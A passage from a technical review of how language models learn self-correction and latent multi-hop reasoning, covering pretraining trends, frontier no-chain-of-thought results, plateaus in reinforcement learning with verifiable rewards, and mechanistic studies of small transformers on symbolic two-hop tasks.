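$$a_{\text{wait}} = e\,a_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,a_{\text{none}}$$

where $e$ is how often the model acknowledges an error after "Wait,". The other two terms are its accuracy when told of the mistake and its accuracy with no added words and no acknowledgement. Suppose these are 60% and 10%. If $e$ then rises from 20% to 60%, accuracy doubles from 20% to 40%, although the model has become no better at repairing an error it knows about.

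#### Steady averages and single problems

These results show that average performance improves over much of pretraining, but a high correlation does not show that it improves smoothly. If 40 checkpoints were evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, with an accuracy of zero at the first 20 and 100% at the last 20, the correlation would be 0.87, higher than Essential AI's average of 0.76. The evidence for steady improvement is that the plotted scores rise over many checkpoints.

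Performance on the 8,223 problems in the GSM8K-Platinum set with planted errors could jump at different times for each problem while the average changes smoothly, as happened with the 500 subtasks of Michaud and colleagues. Ruling this out would require tracking the probability of a correct answer to each problem across closely spaced checkpoints. The correlations also combine three model sizes, so part of the trend comes from comparing larger models with smaller ones.

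Self-correction begins early in pretraining. After 38 billion tokens, about 1% of its pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model could already write "42.6 is not a whole number" and start a problem again. Correction also became more efficient with more pretraining, as later checkpoints of the largest model generally needed fewer words to solve a given number of problems, although Essential AI excluded one outlying checkpoint from this comparison.

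### Latent reasoning in models trained on web text

Latent reasoning develops much more slowly in models of similar size. *Physics of Language Models* shows this with a two-hop birth-year question. The prompt contains all the facts needed and is only about 100 tokens long.

Every model could retrieve a birth year stated directly in a short prompt at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop question, the models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters stayed within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%. If a model solves some questions and guesses the rest, a score of 50% means that it solves about a quarter of them:

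$$0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.50$$

Even this advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The reported scores are also slightly inflated because they use the best of two or three learning rates for each model. Changing the wording, the answer format or the type of fact made little difference.

These figures come from the end of training, so they can't show whether the 8-billion-parameter models improved gradually or suddenly. They do show that models of that size learn this skill poorly from a trillion tokens of carefully filtered web text. The paper contrasts this with networks of under 100 million parameters, which can learn multi-hop retrieval when their training data contains many examples of it. It recommends adding such examples early in pretraining rather than in later stages.

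When a model has to recall the facts from memory, a test must also rule out shortcuts, such as a direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono. In a test that excluded them, OLMo 7B succeeded in 13 of 110 usable cases, or 12%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 19%.

Whether a model can combine facts also depends on how it learned them. Balesni and colleagues taught invented facts to already trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. A model that can combine some facts therefore can't necessarily combine those it learns later. Perhaps real facts appear in more varied contexts during pretraining, which makes them easier to use as intermediate steps.

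### Latent reasoning in larger and newer models

Much larger models can combine facts without writing out steps, though how well they do so depends on where the facts are. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImplicitHop* with chains of facts from Wikidata, an online database. A two-hop question might be "What year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They removed chains whose ends had an obvious direct link, and tested a model's memory only on chains in which it could recall each individual fact.

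To test the same kind of reasoning from the prompt, they replaced the real names with invented ones so that the model could not rely on memory. They also mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right chain from its start.

The questions in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* also require facts from memory. The table shows these results beside those for the 8-billion-parameter models.

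| Study | Models | Source of facts | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physics of Language Models* | 8-billion-parameter transformers | Prompt | About 50% (guessing: 33%) | – | – |
| Detkov and colleagues | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | Prompt | 100% | At least 94% | 81% for Kimi |
| Detkov and colleagues | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | Memory | 37–64% | – | At most 12% |
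| Greenblatt | GPT-4 | Memory | 9.7% | 3.9% | Near chance |
| Greenblatt | Gemini 3 Pro | Memory | 60% | 34% | Near chance |

The tests differ too much to compare their percentages directly, but the same models do much better when the facts are in the prompt than when they must recall them from memory. Greenblatt found a similar gap in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When the prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated the problem, the model answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. This task requires only exact text matching, so doing well on it doesn't show that a model can combine facts stored in its weights.

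Two-hop reasoning tasks vary greatly in difficulty, and some are hard even when the prompt contains all the necessary facts. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but could name a point exactly two connections away only 9–40% of the time. In this task, the model must also check that its answer isn't a direct neighbour, and the connections have no labels such as "director" to guide the search.

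Accuracy falls faster as chains get longer than a fixed error rate per hop would predict. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy was 99% at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. The ratio of each score to the one before it fell from 82% to 72% to 50%. A limited number of layers could cause this pattern, but these scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

#### How reliable the frontier results are

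Gemini's result in Greenblatt's test depended partly on the count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without it, accuracy fell from 60% to 46% on two-hop questions and from 34% to 18% on three-hop questions. The count gives the model more positions at which to compute before it answers, though it adds no facts.

Gemini has no setting that turns its written reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the answer to discourage reasoning and marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden, and Greenblatt put the probability that this greatly inflated the results at a little under 10%. The results also depend on which facts the questions use. With better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

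Models have also improved faster than some predictions. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps by 2026. When asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly in all 128 attempts. A harder question was which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered it correctly 80% of the time with the meaningless count and 20% without it. A model can look up both facts for the first question in parallel and then add them, but the harder question requires another lookup that depends on the sum.

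A later analysis, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle roughly four to five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysis suggests that looped models may be especially good at multi-hop reasoning, because a second pass would give them another chance to look up facts stored in their early layers.

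Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. It measures how long people take on questions that a model answers correctly half the time without written reasoning. This time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and has doubled roughly every year since 2019. With written reasoning, it has grown about twice as fast since GPT-4. Redwood Research had to use a language model to estimate human solving times for some benchmarks, so the trend is more informative than the exact number of minutes.

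These comparisons of finished models show large gains between generations, but not how quickly the ability arrived in any one training run.

### Why reinforcement learning can stall

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's answers, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running the model's code. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives answer $i$ the score

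$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, the rewards are all the same and no answer scores higher than another, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

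Suppose each update uses 48 problems with 16 answers each, and all the problems are equally hard. The number of useful groups then depends strongly on the model's success rate:

| Success rate per answer | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with at least one correct answer | 0.16% | 1.6% | 15% | 81% |
| Correct answers per update, on average | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8 | 77 |

At a success rate of 0.01%, the model finds a correct answer only about once every 13 updates. Each success makes later successes slightly more likely.

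A simple model shows how this can produce a plateau. Let the success rate be $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the only number that training can change. If training follows the gradient of the expected reward, $\theta$ increases at the rate $p(1-p)$, and therefore

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

A model that starts with a success rate of 0.1% takes about 1,000 time units to reach 10%, but only about 27 more to reach 90%. If it starts at 1%, it reaches 10% in about 95 units. GRPO rescales the rewards and would give different times, but it also depends on the model producing some correct answers.

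In pretraining, by contrast, a model gets an error signal at every token, even when it cannot complete a whole problem. This also helps explain why reinforcement learning can build on pretraining. A model that already corrects some mistakes after pretraining will occasionally reach a right answer, and reinforcement learning can then reward the reasoning that led to it. Essential AI suggests that a model may need a critical level of self-reflection before it can become a good reasoner, but has not tested this.

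### From no successes to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose problems on which ordinary reinforcement learning should stall. They based the problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build machines to sort robots by the colours on a tape. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. In the main set, the program had to accept any tape that contained a particular sequence of colours.

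The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. When Sun and colleagues rewarded it only for programs that passed every test case, it made no progress. They then rewarded it for the share of test cases its programs passed. This partial score rose at first but levelled off after about 100 updates, and the model produced almost no fully correct programs.

Sun and colleagues succeeded by training the model first with partial credit and then with the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 updates, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

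The all-or-nothing score hides some of the early progress, as in the ten-step calculation, but this only partly explains the sudden improvement. The score was also the reward, so the lack of complete successes slowed learning itself. Because the problems were very similar, one new strategy could solve nearly all of them at once.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", but the term usually refers to generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data, as in some small networks trained on symbolic two-hop tasks. Sun and colleagues' model was still failing on its training problems during the plateau, so its rise needs a different explanation, even though the two curves look alike.

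#### Ways to shorten the plateau

Saving correct answers and showing them to the model again made the rise come earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final accuracy. Adding feedback about failed test cases made the rise come even earlier but made training less stable.

Training on easier problems helped the model only if they required skills similar to those needed for the main set. Puzzles about recognising other colour patterns helped, but about equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not. On a harder set, the model never wrote a fully correct program, even with partial credit, so a long plateau may not end in a jump.

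A jump also occurred without the partial-credit stage. Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, which it could already do occasionally. Accuracy on the training problems stayed low until about update 200, then jumped to 70%. The trained model could combine skills it had practised separately, such as handling a moving container and handling gravity, in 60–70% of cases. It solved almost no problems with a different kind of motion, such as a ball following a perfectly repeating path.

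These experiments bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Sun and colleagues argue that it can teach new ones, since the original model failed every attempt. However, failing 128 attempts at each of 100 problems would still be compatible with an average success rate of about 0.02%, so the result doesn't prove that the original model had no chance of success. It does show that training can take a model from practically never finding a solution to finding it almost every time.

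### Mixed difficulty can smooth the curve

Real training sets contain both easy and hard problems. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed what this does to the plateaus. In their task, a model starts from a state $y_0$ and applies $L$ operations in order:

$$y_\ell = g_\ell(y_{\ell-1}), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L$$

The model writes each state but gets a reward only if the last one is correct. It can already perform any single operation at the start, but reinforcement learning has to teach its attention layer which operation to use at each step.

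Huang and colleagues proved that the final reward is enough for short problems. For long problems, the initial learning signal shrinks exponentially with $L$, because almost all correct final answers at that stage are lucky guesses that contain no information about the right steps. Supervised training that corrects every step doesn't have this problem, and lets models learn much longer chains from the start.

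They then mixed problems of several lengths, each about $R$ times as long as the one before. Solving the shorter problems sharpens the attention that the longer ones need. If the gaps are large, with $R$ growing as the number $d$ of possible states grows, the plateau between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next is proportional to

$$d^{\,C-1}$$

apart from factors that are the same in both cases and logarithmic terms. Here $C$ is the length of the shortest problems. If $R$ is a fixed number, the plateau is at most proportional to

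$$d^{\,\frac{RC}{R+C}-1}$$

With $C = 10$ and $R = 2$, for example, the exponent falls from 9 to about 0.67. The model starts improving on the next length before it has fully learned the current one. Huang and colleagues compare this to a relay.

In both cases, the model masters a given length quickly once its success rate on that length reaches 1%. Smaller gaps shorten the time between one length's rise in success rate and the next. The average over all lengths can then climb fairly steadily, even though the success rate on each length still rises steeply.

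Huang and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained language models to multiply numbers. Training on many neighbouring digit lengths gave steady progress from easy to hard problems, while large gaps between lengths led to long plateaus, some of which never ended. The proofs cover only a simple network with one attention layer and fixed single-step skills. They show how mixed difficulty can smooth learning, but they can't be used to predict how long a plateau will last in a full-scale language model.

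### Problems that become solvable, and stop being solvable

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, tracked individual mathematics problems through reinforcement learning. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on a fixed set of 1,024 problems for ten updates, and counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 64 answers was correct. They then returned to the checkpoint just before the update at which the most problems became solvable, and repeated training from there with different random samples.

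| | First repetition | Second repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems that went from unsolved to solved | 120 | 117.7 |
| Training problems that went from solved to unsolved | 116 | 102.7 |
| Net gain | 4 | 15 |

The figures are averages over three runs. Nearly as many problems were lost as gained, so most of these changes can't be evidence of lasting progress. Chance alone could produce many of them. If a model has a steady 1% chance of solving a problem, the probability of at least one success in 64 attempts is

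$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 47\%$$

Two such tests of an unchanged model would therefore disagree about half the time. Identifying a real jump would require many more attempts per problem and a higher success rate that persists across several later checkpoints.

Zhu and colleagues also found that when a model was close to solving a problem, its failed answers tended to show more uncertainty near the beginning. They measured this by dividing the average number of plausible next tokens in the first fifth of an answer by the average over the whole answer. High early uncertainty may mean that the model is still exploring different approaches, or it may just be more common on problems that the model already has a small chance of solving.

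They used this signal to learn from groups in which every answer was wrong. Their method pushes the model away more strongly from failures with high early uncertainty, where a small change is more likely to lead it to a different approach. The model solved more problems than with ordinary GRPO during the first 50 updates, but GRPO later caught up. With 256 attempts per problem, the new method scored 10.0 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 6.6 points higher on the 2025 one, or about three and two more of the 30 problems in each.

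Scores on broad benchmarks can rise steadily even when a model learns some problems suddenly, because the benchmarks combine problems learned at different times with others whose results fluctuate by chance. Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that a model cannot solve even in many attempts. Otherwise, gains on easier problems can hide both a long plateau and a real jump on the hardest ones.

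## Multi-step reasoning in small models trained from scratch

When a large language model answers a two-hop question correctly, it is hard to rule out that the answer was in its training data. Researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers on invented facts. They can then choose which combinations of facts each model sees and test it on the others throughout training.

### The symbolic two-hop task

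Most of these studies use a design from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. It has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each represented by one meaningless token. Every entity has 20 relations to randomly chosen entities, which gives 40,000 "atomic" facts. Two atomic facts form a chain if one ends at the entity where the other begins:

$$(e_1, r_1) \to e_2, \quad (e_2, r_2) \to e_3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad (e_1, r_1, r_2) \to e_3$$

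In a two-hop question, the network receives $e_1$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ and must output $e_3$ immediately. The bridge entity $e_2$ does not appear in the question.

The training data contains all the atomic facts. Of these, 95% also appear in two-hop training questions and can be called combined facts. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appear only on their own. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) use this division to make four test sets.

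A musical example shows how the sets differ, though the actual data has no meaning. The combined facts might include that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The isolated facts might include that Lennon performed "Jealous Guy" and that he was born in Liverpool.

| Test set | First hop | Second hop | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Combined | Combined | Spouse of the performer of "Imagine" | Yoko Ono |
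| OI | Isolated | Combined | Spouse of the performer of "Jealous Guy" | Yoko Ono |
| IO | Combined | Isolated | Birthplace of the performer of "Imagine" | Liverpool |
| OO | Isolated | Isolated | Birthplace of the performer of "Jealous Guy" | Liverpool |

"I" stands for "in-distribution" and "O" for "out-of-distribution". The II question is also new to the network. Training may have included the question of who is married to the performer of "Mother", another Lennon song, but not the same question about "Imagine".

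Each of the 38,000 combined facts ends at an entity that begins 19 others on average, so they form about 722,000 chains with each other. The usual training set contains 273,600 of these, or about 38%.

### Generalisation long after memorisation

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on this task. After about 14,000 steps, it answered over 99% of the training questions correctly but had never got more than 9.2% of the II questions right. Its accuracy on II questions came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on OO questions was still zero after 2 million steps.

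With 512 examples per step, the network needed about 23 passes through the training data to memorise it and more than 1,000 to generalise almost perfectly, which is grokking in the usual sense.

To see what changed, Wang and colleagues used activation patching and the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer vector into token scores as if it came from the last layer. In the fully trained network, the lower layers look up the first fact, and by layer 5 the position of $r_1$ holds the bridge entity. The upper layers combine this entity with $r_2$ to look up the second fact.

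The bridge entity was already readable in layer 5 when the network had just fitted its training data. It had little influence on the answer at that point, but its influence grew as the network learned to generalise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network first memorised whole questions and later formed the second hop in its upper layers.

Their explanation for the switch is that memorising takes more storage. A network that memorises $n$ atomic facts and $\phi$ two-hop answers per atomic fact has to store

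$$N_{\text{mem}} = (1+\phi)\,n$$

items. The two-hop circuit needs the atomic facts in its lower layers and a second copy, in its upper layers, of those that serve as second hops, so

$$N_{\text{gen}} \le 2n$$

For the usual training set, this means roughly 310,000 items compared with at most 80,000. Training included weight decay, which shrinks unneeded weights and should therefore favour the smaller solution. Stronger weight decay did make the network generalise sooner.

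The formulas also predict that generalisation comes sooner when $\phi$ is larger. With $\phi = 18$, the network reached 96.7% on II questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Changing the number of entities while keeping $\phi$ the same made no clear difference. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the ratio of two-hop to atomic facts matters, not the amount of data.

However, every entity in this design has 20 relations, so a higher ratio also means training covers more of the possible chains. At $\phi = 18$, training covers about 95% of them, and the II questions are the rest. The experiments can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of coverage.

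The storage argument also explains why the network fails on OO questions. No training question uses an isolated fact as its second hop, so training doesn't push the network to store a copy of these facts in its upper layers. The network did generalise to isolated facts on another task, in which it compared a property of two entities. It can look up both facts in the same layers for a comparison, so it doesn't need a second copy.

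### Why the second hop is harder

Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts only in pairs, so they could not tell which hop caused the failure. Ye and colleagues tested the hops separately. Their network first memorised its training data, then learned to answer II questions, and then, more slowly, OI questions. It never learned to answer questions whose second hop was an isolated fact.

They then removed some combined facts from the second hop of every training question, but kept them in the first hop and as standalone facts. The network failed on new questions that needed these facts as second hops, but performed the same on other questions. Facts that appeared more often as second hops in training became usable in that role earlier.

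The first hop is easier because a transformer reads from left to right. Its internal state after "Jealous Guy" and "performer" is the same whether or not another relation follows. Training on this fact alone therefore trains the same state that the two-hop question uses. The upper layers can use that state if it resembles the one they learned to use in questions about "Imagine".

Ye and colleagues measured this resemblance by the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. States for the same bridge entity became more alike as II accuracy rose. States from isolated facts became similar to them later, as OI accuracy rose. This last stage occurred when isolated facts made up 5% or 20% of all atomic facts, but not when they made up 50% or 70%.

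A state can contain the bridge entity before the upper layers can use it. During the memorisation stage, the logit lens already identified the bridge entity from combined facts 92.1% of the time, although the network answered hardly any new questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the resemblance directly with activation patching, again in an 8-layer network. In the musical example, this would mean taking a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" and replacing the layer-5 state for Lennon with the one from "performer of Jealous Guy". If the network still answers "Yoko Ono", it can use the two states interchangeably. These replacements rarely worked early in training. Replacements from combined facts began to work as II accuracy rose, and those from isolated facts began to work later, as OI accuracy rose.

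#### What the upper layers learn

Zhang and colleagues also examined why a fact learned in isolation can't serve as a second hop. When "Lennon" and "birthplace" appear as input tokens, the network's lower layers already retrieve Liverpool, and the upper layers only convert this result into an answer. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive an internal representation of Lennon and must retrieve the birthplace themselves, which training on the isolated fact doesn't train them to do.

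For atomic facts, a linear formula could predict the last layer's vector almost perfectly from the layer-5 vector at the same position. It worked much less well for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers still did a substantial part of the computation there.

Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on isolated facts, feeding them internal states instead of tokens. This training included no two-hop questions, but accuracy on IO and OO questions improved substantially. The result also fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, since the extra training could have stored the missing copy in the upper layers.

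A simpler remedy is a looped network. Zhang and colleagues passed the data through one four-layer block twice, so the second pass could use the same stored facts without needing another copy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Looped network and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
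| GPT-style, sentences based on Wikidata | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama-style, sentences based on Wikidata | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

The ordinary network stayed near chance on IO and OO questions. In the looped network, the bridge entity's representation at the start of the second pass had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the representation of the same entity read as a token, compared with about zero in the ordinary network. This high similarity is probably why the looped network's second pass could process the entity like a normal input.

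#### A correct answer without two lookups

A network can succeed on new combinations without performing two lookups. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained networks on atomic facts and on examples that mapped each bridge entity to itself. These networks succeeded on two-hop questions although they had seen none in training, whereas networks trained without the identity examples failed.

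Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified network that adds up a fixed set of scores from each input token. In the musical example, "Lennon" raises the scores of both "Lennon", because of the trivial examples, and "Yoko Ono", because of the atomic fact. "Imagine" also has to raise the score of "Lennon". Training tends to produce weights with a simple shared structure, so "Imagine" acquires the rest of Lennon's pattern and begins to raise the score of "Yoko Ono" too. The network then predicts the spouse directly from the song.

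This shortcut works best when each entity takes part in few chains. Accuracy was almost perfect with one type of first-hop relation and fell as the number of types rose to nine. GPT-2's accuracy fell much as the simplified network's did, so it may have used the same shortcut. The task had only one second-hop relation. In the design of Wang and colleagues, each bridge entity leads to many different answers, so such a direct link would work less well.

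### When the facts are in the prompt

Learning is much more abrupt in a task where the network reads all the facts in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. Each prompt contained five two-hop chains in a mixed order, followed by the first entity of one of them. For example, if the facts include A→B and B→C and the prompt ends with A, the right answer is C. The entities changed at random from prompt to prompt, so memorising them would not help.

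In about 400 training steps, the network learned to choose evenly among the five entities that ended a chain, which made it right about 20% of the time. Around step 800, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The guessing relied on elimination. B appears both after an arrow and before one, while C appears only after an arrow. The first layer copies the entity before each arrow to the position of the entity after it. In the second layer, the same positions also receive the entities that stood before earlier arrows. The last layer adds up the scores from all these positions. Each position raises the score of its own entity and lowers the scores of the entities copied to it, so the scores for B and E roughly cancel out, and C and F end up with the highest scores.

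After the jump, the network followed the chain:

1. The first layer copies A to the position of B, and B to the position of C, as before.
2. In the second layer, the final A finds the position that holds a copy of A, and retrieves B.
3. In the third layer, it finds the position that holds a copy of B, and retrieves C.

Each lookup works much like an induction head and takes one layer, so following $k$ hops this way takes $k+1$ layers. In theory, a transformer can follow $k$ hops with a number of layers that grows only as $\log k$, but the network did not learn that solution.

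#### A model with three parameters

To explain the jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the three steps to three strengths, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. They used a simplified attention formula,

$$S(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M}$$

which gives the share of attention that goes to one item with score $u$ when $M$ other items have a score of zero. With $N$ tokens in the prompt and $V$ possible entities, the loss is

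$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N)$$

$$L = -\ln S(30\,w_3, V)$$

Here $w_1$ is how well the first layer copies, and $w_2$ and $w_3$ are how strongly the final token attends to the correct bridge entity and the correct answer, respectively.

All three parameters start at zero. With $N = 23$, $w_1$ is then about 0.04 and $w_2$ about 0.02, so $\gamma$ has less than a thousandth of its full effect. The other two parameters have no effect until $\gamma$ has grown, because the loss depends on them only through the product $\gamma w_1 w_2$. So the loss hardly changes for about 1,000 steps, and then all three parameters rise together and the loss drops. The reasoning is the same as in Reddy's three-number model of a single induction circuit.

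The three-parameter model leaves out guessing and lacks the early improvement that the full network showed. Guo and colleagues conclude that learning to guess causes the slow phase and learning to follow the chain causes the jump. The simulation shows that the chain-following circuit can produce a jump on its own, but it doesn't rule out that having first learned to guess affects the timing of the jump in the full network.

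Guo and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Adding one irrelevant chain to the prompt halved the probability the model assigned to the right answer, as if it were guessing between the two chains. They then trained it further on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, and it also did well on prompts with four irrelevant chains. A model that follows the chain should be able to do this, but so might a model that tells the chains apart in another way. They compared the model only before and after the extra training, so we can't tell from this result whether the change was abrupt.

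### Longer chains

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a problem that can take many more steps. A 6-layer network with one head per layer reads the connections of a 16-point tree in random order, then gives the path from the root to a chosen end point. After training on 150,000 trees, the network found the whole path in 99.7% of new trees.

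The network works backwards from the goal. For each connection, the first layer copies the starting point to the position of the end point. In later layers, "deduction heads", which work like induction heads in reverse, find the connection that leads to the current point and retrieve the point before it, so each layer moves up one level of the tree.

In a six-layer network, this method can climb at most five levels. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other points in parallel, stores the results at positions that are no longer in use, and joins these partial paths in its late layers. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of these positions, answers hardly changed for paths of up to five steps but became much worse for longer ones. As a fallback, the last two layers raise the scores of neighbouring points that lead further into the tree.

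On this task, a transformer can write out intermediate steps instead of using more layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer that first writes out the path from the goal to the root of a tree and then reverses it. The order matters because each node can have several children but only one parent.

#### The cost of each extra hop

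If every entity has 20 relations, each extra hop multiplies the number of possible chains by 20. The 40,000 atomic facts form 800,000 two-hop chains and 16 million three-hop chains. A network that has learned a general procedure would not need to see a fixed share of these chains. Still, *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a study by Yao and colleagues in which the data needed for latent reasoning grew exponentially with the number of hops. The models needed considerably less data when they trained on easier examples first.

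Ye and colleagues reduced their three-hop task to 1,000 entities and 120,000 training questions. The network again learned to answer new questions made only of combined facts. It could use an isolated fact as the first hop, but not as the second or third.

#### One theory for several tasks

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that covers ordinary induction, multi-hop tasks with the facts in the prompt, and in-context n-grams, where the network must match several preceding tokens instead of one. In all these tasks the network has to find and combine short blocks of tokens, and the particular tokens don't matter.

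They prove that if the weights start out as a mixture of certain simple actions, such as attending to the previous position or matching a token that an earlier head retrieved, training keeps them in that form. For a two-layer network with one head per layer, 28 numbers are enough to describe the mixture. The proof assumes attention-only networks in which the parts that write each head's output stay fixed. They found experimentally that training draws ordinary starting weights towards such a mixture.

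Musat and colleagues trained deeper networks on two-hop questions and could identify the learned circuits from these numbers. The circuits performed the expected lookups and a few extra actions that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens.

They also analysed competition between memorisation and induction, although only for single lookups. Once the network has memorised the common pairs of tokens, the learning signal for induction falls to a fraction

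$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

of its former strength. Here $f_r$ is the share of questions about tokens too rare to memorise, and $f_v$ is the share of the remaining questions where the prompt contradicts the memorised pair. With 10% and 20%, for example, the signal falls to 28%. Something similar may delay the networks of Wang and colleagues, which have little left to gain on their training questions once they have memorised them.

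Musat and colleagues also report sharp transitions, but between training runs. In a three-layer network, small differences in the starting weights determined which pair of layers formed the induction circuit. Their theory does not predict how suddenly a network learns to follow several hops.

### Delayed or sudden?

In their survey, Pan and colleagues conclude from such work that language models often acquire multi-step reasoning suddenly, through phase transitions. Their main evidence is the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues. Pan and Ye worked on both the survey and the study by Ye and colleagues. But a long delay before an improvement does not show whether the improvement itself is sudden or gradual.

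| Network and task | Before the improvement | The improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, two hops | At most 9.2% on new questions by step 14,000 | Continues until almost 100% at about step 700,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, two hops | Memorises the training questions first | Steady rise to 100% on II questions |
| Ye and colleagues, three hops | – | Steady rise on questions made of combined facts |
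| Ye and colleagues, two hops, 1.5 billion parameters | Memorises the training questions first | Gradual on II questions, unstable on OI questions |
| Guo and colleagues, facts in the prompt | Guesses among the chains | Abrupt rise to nearly 100% around step 800 |

In Wang and colleagues' run, memorisation took about 2% of the 700,000 steps, leaving the other 98% for accuracy on new questions to rise. These figures don't show exactly how long accuracy took to go from 10% to 90%, but Wang and colleagues describe it as improving with further training and the circuit as forming gradually. Such a rise would look much steeper on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one.

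The delay almost disappeared when training covered nearly all the chains, so it isn't a fixed feature of two-hop learning either. In the table, only Guo and colleagues' results clearly show a sudden change during training. Their task differs because it gives the facts in the prompt, so the network can't begin by memorising answers.

Each of the steady curves averages over about 3,000 questions, so it could still hide sudden changes on single questions. Ye and colleagues found that models learned to answer questions at different times, depending on how often each question's second hop had appeared in training. These differences would smooth the average even if accuracy on each question rose suddenly. The internal measurements also changed gradually, but they are averages too.

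The survey reports that during large-scale pretraining, models move from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of data. This would smooth a language model's overall improvement in the same way.

### What carries over to language models

The experiments show that an ordinary transformer can learn to combine stored facts without writing out intermediate steps, but they are a poor guide to when a language model will do so. Wang and colleagues trained their network on the same data more than 1,000 times, while language models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times. Natural text may also contain too few examples of combined facts. Pan and colleagues cite work by Abramov and colleagues, who found that real datasets often have too low a ratio of two-hop to atomic facts, and that adding artificial two-hop examples can make up for this.

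The explanation of second-hop failure is more useful because it makes predictions. A fact that a model has learned only in isolation should work as a first hop before it works as a second. This is consistent with Balesni and colleagues' finding that models failed to combine two newly taught facts but could succeed when one was already familiar. If the explanation is right, models combining one new and one familiar fact should fail more often when the new fact is the second hop.

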